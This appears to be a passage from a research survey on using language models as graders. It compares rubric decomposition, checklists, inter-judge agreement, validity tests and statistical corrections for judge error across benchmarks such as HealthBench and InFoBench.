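| BioTAQ | Item by item | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |

Splitting the rubric into separate verdicts did worse for every judge on the three benchmarks where experts had given an overall score, but better on average where experts had graded item by item. A formula that combines separate verdicts can reproduce an expert's overall score only if it weighs them as the expert did, whereas a judge that reads the whole rubric can do its own weighing. This is a good reason to keep the rubric whole if a developer wants to predict experts' overall scores. It doesn't show that the separate verdicts were wrong, because nobody had labelled the individual items on those three benchmarks.

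BioTAQ is closer to the rubrics in HealthBench, since its items are facts or steps that an answer either contains or lacks. Only the three small judges improved on BioTAQ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144. With 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, though Haiku's is probably real. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt, and they recommend trying the list for such models and for long rubrics.

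HarmBench is the best evidence for overall judgement. Its rules are mostly conditions that a reply must meet, such as being harmful and being an instance of what the user requested. A reply that fails any of them should get no credit, but a weighted sum can give it partial credit for meeting the others. This partial credit probably explains much of the large gap, and the chest-pain rubric has the same fault.

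Some of the losing methods also had defects that had little to do with splitting. The decomposed essay rubric that Dev and colleagues print calls for evidence "from source texts", although the instructions to their human graders said that no source text was expected. It gives structure and coherence 49 percent of the weight and language only 8 percent. Someone checked the rubric by hand and changed nothing. The optimised essay prompt they print uses a scale of 1 to 4, although the experts had used 1 to 6. On TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same error and standard error after optimisation, which suggests they were giving every record the same score. These failures are a reason to be cautious about letting models rewrite rubrics, as is the 20-point fall when Sharma and colleagues tried it.

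The simplest argument for grading with the whole rubric at once is cost. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, while administrative assistants without expertise in writing took five hours each, at a cost of $300, and had a slightly higher error (0.159 against 0.134). Grading a single answer against a list of 22 items needs 22 calls to the model.

### Separate calls, examples and context

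Huynh and colleagues looked more closely at how to present criteria to a judge. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade essays on three topics, which people had scored both overall and on traits such as organisation and word choice. They also had the models grade responses to 50 instructions from the InFoBench benchmark. The same three experts had rated each response from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

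They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders order pairs of outputs. It is 1 if the orders match completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Like other correlations, it doesn't measure whether one grader is stricter than the other.

They graded the traits in three ways: all in one call ("batched"), one per call ("separate"), and one per call with added context and three scored examples ("edited"). The three essay topics have 13 traits in total, and the table counts the traits on which each change made a statistically significant difference:

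| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate instead of batched | 6 better, 4 worse, 3 unclear | 11 better, 2 unclear |
| Edited instead of separate | 13 better | 2 better, 3 worse, 8 unclear |

Examples and context helped GPT-4o on every trait, while separate calls alone had mixed effects. Llama showed the opposite pattern. On one topic, the edits raised GPT-4o's τ for word choice from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Improving a rubric using one judge could therefore make it worse for another, as happened with the strict prompt on RuVerBench.

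On InFoBench, asking each question in a separate call raised GPT-4o's τ from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. With all the questions in one call, both models answered "yes" far too readily. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences every later answer. Separate calls also did better in RubricEval and on RuVerBench's coding trajectories. Adding examples to the separate calls hardly helped on InFoBench, perhaps because the examples answered different questions from the ones the judge was grading.

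The overall ratings seem to beat the separate questions on InFoBench, with a τ of 0.536 for GPT-4o compared with 0.464. But the two figures have different ceilings. Huynh and colleagues turned the judge's answers into graded scores using the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If people's labels are plain yes-or-no answers and a share p of them are "yes", the highest τ that such a judge can reach is about

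τ_max = √(2p(1 − p))

The ceiling on τ is 0.71 when yes-or-no labels are evenly divided and 0.57 when 80 percent are "yes". For a five-level rating with equally common levels, it is 0.89. A τ of 0.464 for the questions could therefore represent better agreement than 0.536 for the ratings. On the essays, where both kinds of label have several levels, neither approach was consistently ahead. Separating the traits seemed to help most on the topic with the most complicated overall rubric.

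Huynh and colleagues also compared the experts' overall ratings on InFoBench with the share of questions the same experts answered "yes", and found a τ of only 0.53 to 0.55. Supporters of overall judgement would expect this, because an expert who rates a whole response can consider things the questions leave out. But overall ratings on this benchmark were also unreliable. Furuhashi and colleagues report a correlation between annotators' ratings of 0.353 on its easy half and 0.519 on its hard half. Ratings that noisy would match even a complete list poorly.

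### Checklists as an aid to an overall verdict

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge that gives an overall verdict does better when given a checklist. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, using six different sets of instructions. Eight judge models answered each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", then decided on an overall verdict themselves, without a formula to add up the answers.

The judges chose the better of two responses for 885 pairs and rated 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5. Each judge first graded every case ten times without a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues then tried using the checklist only where those ten verdicts were inconsistent.

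This selective use brought a significant improvement on the pairs in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but in none on the ratings. On the pairs, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, which supports writing criteria down even when the judge gives an overall verdict. On the ratings, every judge did best with one kind of checklist and worst with another, and the best kind differed from judge to judge. A developer without human scores to test against could not tell which kind to choose.

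Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time, using the smallest judge. In checklists that had moved the judge's scores away from people's, removing an item brought the scores closer again for about 40 percent of items. Chance could produce a similar figure even if none of the items were harmful. The judge's scores vary between runs, so removing an item that had no effect would seem to help about half the time. Most of the measured effects were small. When people read a sample of the items whose removal had seemed to help, they considered over 85 percent of them usable.

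Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human ratings are partly to blame. Most of the instructions in both sets allowed many acceptable responses, so people could easily have rated similar responses differently. If so, a list would be faulted for not predicting scores that another group of people would not have given either.

### What a list shows that a score doesn't

Defenders of lists can accept much of this and still want a separate verdict on each criterion, because it shows what went wrong. A developer can't tell from a rating of 2 out of 5 for the chest-pain reply whether the model failed to recognise an emergency or recommended the wrong medicine. A judge can explain its rating, but two explanations may mention different faults, so nobody can count how often each fault occurs. With a fixed list, a developer can see that a new version of the model has stopped asking about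 other symptoms, even if its average score has not changed.

Shared criteria also give graders specific points to disagree about. In ASCD's *Making Assessment Meaningful*, the assessment specialist Spandel says that teachers who accept a common rubric rate papers very consistently. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists may improve feedback and reduce the training raters need, but call for more research on both.

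Developers can keep these benefits without adding up the points. In the method that Furuhashi and colleagues used, a judge records a verdict on every item and then decides how much each one matters. Applied to the chest-pain reply, the judge could mark urgent care "not met" and fail the whole reply, while still recording what it did well. The weighing is the weak point, because two judges could agree on all four criteria and still give different scores, and the list would not settle which was right. If the list's author already knows that a reply that doesn't recommend urgent care must fail, a compulsory criterion like those in Mind2Web 2 gives the same result every time. Letting the judge weigh the items is worth the loss of reliability only for faults that the list's author did not foresee.

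## Whether agreement shows that verdicts are right

Developers cannot have experts check every verdict, so many treat agreement between several judge models as a sign that the verdicts are right, whether the models grade by a list of criteria or give one overall score. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each get 20 percent of verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three agree on 52 percent of outputs (0.8³ + 0.2³), and only 1.5 percent of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every output, and 20 percent of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would put more trust in the judges who make the same mistakes.

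Models are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. When a criterion leaves a question open, the models may therefore all answer it the same way. Han and Kim also cite work arguing that judges can agree because they all respond to the same surface features of a text.

### What validity means and how to test it

Psychologists had to work out how to check a test that has no answer key. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished four types of validity. Researchers check predictive validity by comparing test scores with an outside measure taken later, and concurrent validity by comparing them with one taken at about the same time. Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the subject. Construct validity matters for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Researchers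 test it by checking whether the scores behave as a theory of the quality predicts.

Empathy in a chatbot's reply is one such quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmark scores, too, are only estimates of a model's underlying abilities, and that AI researchers should test those scores with psychologists' methods. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same theory to judge models.

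One way to test a rubric is to have experts review what its criteria cover. The guideline check on HealthBench Professional was only part of such a review, because it found criteria that lacked support but could not find requirements that the physicians had forgotten. A chest-pain rubric with no criterion about urgent care could pass this kind of check, and graders might still agree perfectly on every criterion in it.

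Another test compares verdicts with those of experts or with later outcomes, such as whether people who received high-scoring replies reached hospital sooner. Outcomes are more convincing, but they take longer to collect and depend on much besides the reply, so researchers usually use experts' verdicts instead.

Experts' own inconsistency limits how well any judge can do on that comparison. Let r_JJ be the correlation between two judges and r_EE the correlation between two experts. If judges and experts measure the same quality and their errors are unrelated, a judge and an expert should correlate at about

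r_JE = √(r_JJ × r_EE)

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found much more agreement among three judge models (alpha 0.41) than among three human annotators (alpha 0.09) on how comprehensive a legal analysis was. But each judge model's correlation with the annotators' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judge models follow a pattern they share with each other rather than human judgement.

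But if alpha is treated as a rough correlation, the average of three such annotators has a reliability of only about 0.23. The formula then predicts a correlation of about 0.31 even if judges and annotators measure exactly the same thing. The lower end of the observed range suggests some mismatch, but these annotators are too inconsistent to show whether there is one.

### Edits that should change one verdict and no other

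A researcher can learn more about a judge by changing one thing in an output. In the chest-pain reply, replacing "If it has not eased in an hour, go to an emergency department" with "Go to an emergency department now" should change a strict grader's verdict on urgent care from "not met" to "met". The verdict on the antacid should stay the same. If both verdicts change, the judge is probably grading on its general impression of the reply. If neither changes, it isn't applying the urgent-care criterion to what the reply advises.

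In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven judges in four domains. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They define invariance as the share of style-only edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of edits to meaning that change it. A judge that passes every claim has perfect invariance but zero sensitivity.

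Three people labelled all 478 edits, because letting a model decide which ones changed the meaning would have made the test circular. The researchers kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges therefore changed their verdicts about six times as often after a change in meaning as after a change in style, but they still missed two-thirds of the changes in meaning. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5 percent of verdicts, while making it more certain by removing a hedge such as "may" changed only 21.0 percent.

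The invariance figure is probably too high. The annotators could not agree on whether padding a claim changed its meaning, so the researchers dropped the edits that added length, even though length is known to sway judges. The sensitivity figure depends on the cut-offs applied to the judges' graded scores, which kept invariance at 0.90 or more. Different cut-offs could catch more changes in meaning but raise more false alarms about style.

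*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the criterion but not the output. They sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of the criteria. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs with replies from Gemma and 32.2 percent of pairs with replies from LLaMA.

A reversed criterion doesn't always call for a reversed verdict, so these rates may be less bad than they look. A reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and "states that antibiotics treat viral infections". Unless every reversal was a strict negation, some of the unchanged verdicts were correct.

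### Rewriting disputed criteria without human labels

Judges often disagree most about a few criteria, so one might improve a rubric by finding and rewording those criteria, without paying for human labels. Han and Kim tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

They used three datasets that already had human ratings. SummEval supplied 400 news summaries, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. HealthBench supplied 1,000 physician-labelled cases, and USR Topical-Chat supplied 360 chatbot replies with ratings for six qualities. The procedure had five steps:

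1. Opus 5.5 split the rubrics into 75 sub-criteria, with each of HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria counting as one.
2. It tried to match each sub-criterion to one of four programs, which checked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting debris and overlap with the source text. It matched none of them, so the experiment says nothing about moving criteria into code.
3. All five judges graded a fifth of the data. Han and Kim picked the sub-criteria with the most disagreement, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
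4. Opus 5.5 rewrote each of these once, after reading the outputs that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where the data allowed, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
5. As a control, Opus 5.5 rewrote the same number of other sub-criteria, which Han and Kim had picked at random.

Each version of the rubric had 23 rewritten sub-criteria. The judges then graded the other four-fifths of the data. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent interval excluded zero. The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed sub-criteria, with these intervals:

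| | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Alpha, compared with the control | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |
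| Agreement with people, compared with the control | −0.022 (−0.043 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.027 to 0.013) | −0.012 (−0.025 to 0.001) |

Agreement with people is Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

On SummEval, it mattered that the rewritten sub-criteria were the disputed ones, since rewriting others in the same way had little effect on alpha. But the experiment detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts. The interval runs from a fall of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021, so that agreement may still have changed.

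Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor didn't know how the human raters had read an unclear sub-criterion. If Opus 5.5 rewrote "appropriately recommends urgent care" as "tells the user to go to an emergency department", the judges would agree on passing the reply with the hour's delay, but physicians who had read "appropriately" as "at once" would still fail it. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

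Agreement with people was lower than in the control on all three datasets, but the confidence interval for each difference includes zero, so this only weakly suggests that building consensus can reduce agreement with people. Agreement on HealthBench also appeared to fall relative to the original rubric, but the drop was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons.

HealthBench was a weak test of the method because the five rewritten criteria covered only 120 of the 799 test cases. Disagreement on those cases would have had to fall by about half to raise overall alpha by 0.05. The SummEval result is also limited, because the editor and three of the five judges are Claude models, which may interpret Claude's wording the same way.

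A side experiment shows even more clearly that validity can fall while agreement holds steady. When the same judges used HealthBench's official grading prompt instead of Han and Kim's, their macro F1 against the physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.619. Their alpha barely changed, from 0.375 to 0.369, so a developer tracking only alpha would have missed the drop in F1.

### Discarding disputed criteria

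The other response to disagreement is to drop the criteria that cause it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply each criterion:

q = (a + n_agree) ÷ (a + b + n_total)

Here n_total is the number of outputs the judges graded on that criterion, and n_agree is the number on which they all agreed. The constants a and b express what the researchers assume before seeing any verdicts. Chen, Sun and colleagues set both to 1, a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of agreement as equally likely.

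If the judges agree on 8 outputs out of 10, q is (1 + 8) ÷ (2 + 10) = 0.75. The researchers would discard this criterion under the strictest cut-off they tried, 0.80. With 9 agreements, q would be 0.83 and they would keep it. The prior also keeps q from being high when the sample is small, so perfect agreement on two outputs gives only 0.75.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and those labels was 0.604 with every criterion included and 0.743 at the filter's 0.80 cut-off. Reported agreement also rose from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97 on two sets of financial tasks, but models supplied the reference labels there, and keeping the criteria on which models agree will naturally raise agreement with a model.

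The legal result is more interesting because the filter is supposed to use no human labels. However, the paper describes a five-member panel of people and models for another analysis of JudgmentBench. If that panel also supplied the filter's agreement counts, human verdicts helped choose the criteria.

Across the legal criteria, a criterion's q also had a correlation of only 0.127 with judges' agreement with people on it, compared with 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial tasks. The judges were also more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the human labels. The filter did not fully remove this leniency because it can only detect errors on which the judges differ.

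### Why discarding can work when rewriting doesn't

The two results are compatible because discarding a criterion can raise accuracy without correcting any verdict. Suppose there are 100 verdicts, 70 on clear criteria and 30 on disputed ones, and the judges' majority is right on 66 of the clear ones and 18 of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 84 percent. Dropping the disputed criteria raises this to 94 percent (66 ÷ 70) without changing any of the remaining verdicts.

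Rewriting keeps all 100 verdicts and is meant to improve the 30 disputed ones. If the judges become unanimous on those 30 but the new wording matches the experts' reading in only 18 cases, agreement rises and accuracy stays at 84 percent. Disagreement is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong, but the editor can't use it to determine which verdict is right.

Discarding criteria makes the rubric cover less. On the financial tasks, the 0.80 cut-off removed 452 of 819 criteria, or 55 percent. Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report how many legal criteria remained, so readers can't tell how much coverage was lost to get the higher kappa.

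The loss matters most when the disputed criterion is the most important one. If a developer drops the urgent-care criterion from the chest-pain rubric, the positive points fall from 20 to 10. A reply that says only "This could be your heart. Are you sweating or short of breath?" then gets a perfect score even though it doesn't tell the user to go to hospital.

A stricter filter can also discard good criteria at random. Luan and colleagues kept a financial criterion only if three judges agreed on every system's output. If each judge makes unrelated errors on 4.5 percent of verdicts, all three agree on a given output 87 percent of the time, but on all ten outputs only 25 percent of the time. With 20 outputs, only 6 or 7 percent of the criteria would survive, not because they were worse but because each had more chances to produce a split verdict. Filtering by rate of agreement, as *CalibratedRubric*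 does, avoids most of this problem.

### Checkable and subjective qualities

Shared errors seem to be a bigger problem for subjective qualities than for ones a grader can check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human raters on 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. The first three columns of figures are average correlations. The last, calculated for this report, is the judge–rater correlation divided by the value that the square-root formula predicts.

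| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a rater | Two raters | Estimated match between the judges' common view and the raters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.58 |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with each other as much as human raters did. If both groups had been measuring the same thing, the correlation between a judge and a rater would have been about 0.36, but it was 0.21. The judges shared a standard for acceptable language that differed from the one the raters shared. The gap was much smaller on task quality, which covers requirements that a grader can verify.

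Task quality is the only objective quality in the study, so the contrast needs to be tested again with other objective qualities. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, although in principle someone can check whether an answer invents facts. The gap between judges and people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

Comparing judges with people can mislead when the two are measured against different references. On task quality, a judge correlated at 0.418 with a single rater but at 0.519 with the average of three raters, because averaging removes some of the raters' errors. Two raters correlated with each other at 0.474, so comparing that figure with 0.519 would suggest that the judge was better than a person. A fair comparison tests the judge and a held-out rater against the same reference.

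Adding judges makes the average verdict steadier but moves it towards the judges' common view. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges like these would match even a single rater on the two subjective qualities. This is probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor. The benefit shrinks more slowly in the standard formula for averages, which closely fits their own results for one to five judges. That formula implies that roughly ten judges would match one rater on hallucinations. But even an unlimited panel would keep the judges' common view, which has an estimated correlation of only 0.67 with the raters'.

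Training three judge models on human labels made them use a much wider range of scores on a separate set of answers about community health, but hardly moved their scores closer to people's. Showing one of the trained models examples with human scores while it graded helped more, though its correlation with human scores reached only 0.184.

Judges have done much better on well-defined tasks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini graded 892 rubric checks. Its kappa with the combined labels of five experts was 0.82, compared with 0.87 between experts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 percent agreement with physicians, and a kappa of 0.852, on answers to patients' questions about surgery. That judge sorted answers into four categories using the same structured framework as the physicians.

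### Judge models and clinicians in Rwanda

Judges can also share gaps in local knowledge. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models on answers that AI models and local clinicians gave to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians had rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as clear communication, omission of important information and understanding of the local context.

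The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, meaning that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95 percent probability. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. This compares how strict the judges and clinicians were on average, not whether they agreed on individual verdicts. A judge could match the clinicians' average while giving high scores to the answers they disliked.

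Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed at 0.90. Krippendorff's alpha, however, was slightly higher among the clinicians (0.55) than among the judges (0.50). The clinicians had discussed any scores more than a point apart, which probably raised their agreement.

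The clearest failure concerned demographic bias. Virtually every judge gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians found bias in some. The judges' near-unanimity was no evidence that the answers were free of bias, though the clinicians could have been wrong about the bias they found. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may differ from people because it is closer to the truth.

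The clinicians had biases too. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer, though better local knowledge could explain part of that. The judges favoured their own model families less than the clinicians favoured other clinicians, but three of the five judges favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

Combining the judges helped only a little. The best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit those clinicians' scores. A plain average of the five judges matched them on only one criterion.

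These results look much worse than GPT-4.1's on HealthBench, but the Rwandan study used five-point ratings of broad qualities instead of yes-or-no criteria. Williams and colleagues also gave the judges a simple prompt with four scored examples and no Rwandan guidelines. Adding those guidelines might narrow the gap. The potential savings are large, since a clinician's rating cost about $9.17 per answer and the most expensive judge's cost about $0.12.

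### Auditing a rubric from several sides

No single figure establishes validity, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits rubrics in four ways. It studies general rubrics that apply to many prompts.

In the first part of the audit, three judge models check the wording of each criterion: whether it tests one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, can be graded from the available record, gives concrete conditions and has a clear scope. The second part measures reliability between judges, across repeated runs and after paraphrasing. The third tests whether a judge using the rubric can predict which of two answers people preferred. The last tests whether an answer can score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose.

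Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from six methods on four sets of human preferences, and no method did best on every part of the audit. The method with the highest agreement between judges, an alpha of 0.58, predicted people's preferences 68.2 percent of the time, while the method with the lowest, an alpha of 0.32, predicted them 68.7 percent of the time.

They also improved one of their own rubrics by selecting criteria on which the answer people preferred tended to score higher. On new pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, while alpha fell from 0.53 to 0.50. The judges came closer to people's preferences but agreed with each other slightly less, which is roughly the reverse of Han and Kim's result on SummEval.

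The rubrics may explain less of the gains than they seem to. In the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured how often criteria applied, the most accurate method's criteria applied to only 3 percent of prompts, so the judges probably relied mostly on their own standards for a good answer. The smallest of the three judges predicted preferences less accurately with the improved rubric than with no rubric.

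## Whether errors in single verdicts change rankings and training

A judge model that often gets single verdicts wrong can still rank AI systems correctly. A benchmark combines thousands of verdicts, and if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to each other, they affect every system in much the same way. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that some training runs tolerate errors too. The opposing view is that a judge's mistakes have common causes, such as a bias toward polished writing, so extra verdicts only repeat them. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that even judges from different companies share these biases.

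### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose a grader gets 95 percent of "met" cases and 80 percent of "not met" cases right. Call these shares q₁ and q₀. If a system's outputs truly meet a share θ of the criteria, the grader will report a pass rate of

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose a grader passes 95 percent of the outputs that should pass (q₁ = 0.95) and fails 80 percent of those that should fail (q₀ = 0.80). For a system with a true pass rate of 60 percent, it reports 65 percent, with 57 points from correct passes and 8 from undeserved ones. For a system with a true rate of 70 percent, it reports 72.5 percent (66.5 plus 6). The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, which is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (q₁ + q₀ − 1 = 0.75).

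Adding criteria makes the two reported rates steadier, but they settle at 65 and 72.5 percent instead of the true 60 and 70. Averaging therefore helps rank the systems correctly but doesn't correct their scores. This grader overrates any system whose true rate is below 80 percent and underrates any whose true rate is above 80 percent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

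θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the second system, the formula gives (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.70, which is the true rate. Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and it reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models they studied. The formula doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can correct the rate but not the score of a single answer.

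### How many human labels the correction needs

Researchers must estimate q₁ and q₀ from cases labelled by people. With 100 labelled "met" cases and 100 "not met" cases, the 95 percent interval around the corrected 70 percent would extend about 5 points either side, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even with unlimited judge verdicts. With 10 of each, it would extend about 16 points either side.

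Human labels alone, on 200 random cases, would give an interval of about 6 points either side, so the judge adds little precision here. A judge that is equally accurate on "met" and "not met" cases has to get about 85 percent of them right before the correction beats using the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons.

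The labels give a much more precise estimate when a researcher compares two systems and the judge's error rates are the same for both. The corrected gap is then the reported gap divided by J, and the same 200 labels would give a corrected gap of 10 points with a margin of about 1.2 points. If the researcher estimated the error rates separately, with 200 labels for each system, the margin would be about 7.4 points.

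### When the judge makes more mistakes on one system

A grader can rank two systems in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose the weaker system, whose true pass rate is 60 percent, writes fluent answers that hide its failures, so the grader catches only 55 percent of them instead of 80 percent. Its reported pass rate rises to 75 percent, above the better system's 72.5 percent. The order reverses if the grader catches fewer than about 61 percent of the weaker system's failures.

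Applying the same correction to both systems makes this worse. It changes 75 and 72.5 to 73.3 and 70, which widens the false lead from 2.5 points to 3.3. The correction divides the gap by J, so it can't change which system is ahead when J is positive.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known correct answers. On the biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than guessing.

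| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from people's average verdict on a labelled sample of one system's outputs and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's average on all the outputs and its average on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, which keeps the estimate closer to the human average. PPI++ was the only method to put the right system ahead, though by three times the true margin. It needs new labels for each system. Lee and colleagues also show that the basic version of the method is biased if the labelled sample's pass rate differs from that of the outputs being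 tested.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with its uncertainty, before trusting a correction. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two systems' values of J were not significantly different. In mathematics, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, but the raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind and the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind.

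### Unrelated and shared errors

Score each verdict's error as +1 for an undeserved pass, −1 for an undeserved fail and 0 if the verdict is right. If 10 percent of verdicts are wrong, half in each direction, the variance of an error is 0.1. The average error over k criteria of equal weight then has a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × [(1 − ρ) ÷ k + ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation shrinks towards zero as k grows. Otherwise it can't fall below √(0.1ρ).

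| Number of criteria | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.071 |

A correlation this small makes little difference with 11 criteria, but with 10,000 it accounts for almost all the remaining error, and another 10,000 criteria applied by the same judge would hardly help. A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes, as the best judges on RuVerBench mostly did.

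Shared errors don't always change a ranking. If a grader passes every answer on the urgent-care criterion, that criterion stops distinguishing between systems but doesn't favour any of them. The ranking can change when the errors correlate with something that one system does more than another, such as writing long answers.

### Agreement on models and on single outputs

Song and colleagues compared how well judges agreed on model rankings and on individual outputs. They had 32 models complete 100 writing tasks, and three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every output from 1 to 10 at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 gradings. The judges' rankings of the models by average score had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for the individual outputs of a single model had an average correlation of only 0.72.

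The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Averaging over 100 outputs reduces disagreement that is independent from one output to the next to a tenth. The models also differed widely, from untuned ones that averaged 1.2 out of 10 to a reasoning model that averaged 7.8, so judges could easily agree on most of the ranking. The 0.99 is little evidence of whether they could reliably order the models in third, fourth and fifth place, which averaged 6.72, 6.69 and 6.62.

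The judges tended to agree least about the models with the best outputs. Across the 32 models, average score and agreement correlated at −0.51. The judges' scores correlated at 0.62 for the top model, DeepSeek-R1, and above 0.85 for most of the weakest models. The very weakest was an exception, at 0.60, because its outputs were so incoherent that the judges differed over how to penalise them. Some of the pattern may be a statistical effect, since correlations fall when outputs are of similar quality.

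Song and colleagues argue that this happens because judges rely on fluency and formatting, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good answers. The judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to one output, an investment pitch for a Chinese company selling after-school tutoring for profit, and none accounted for China's 2021 ban on that business. When each judge had to write out background knowledge on the subject and then its own rubric, Claude gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

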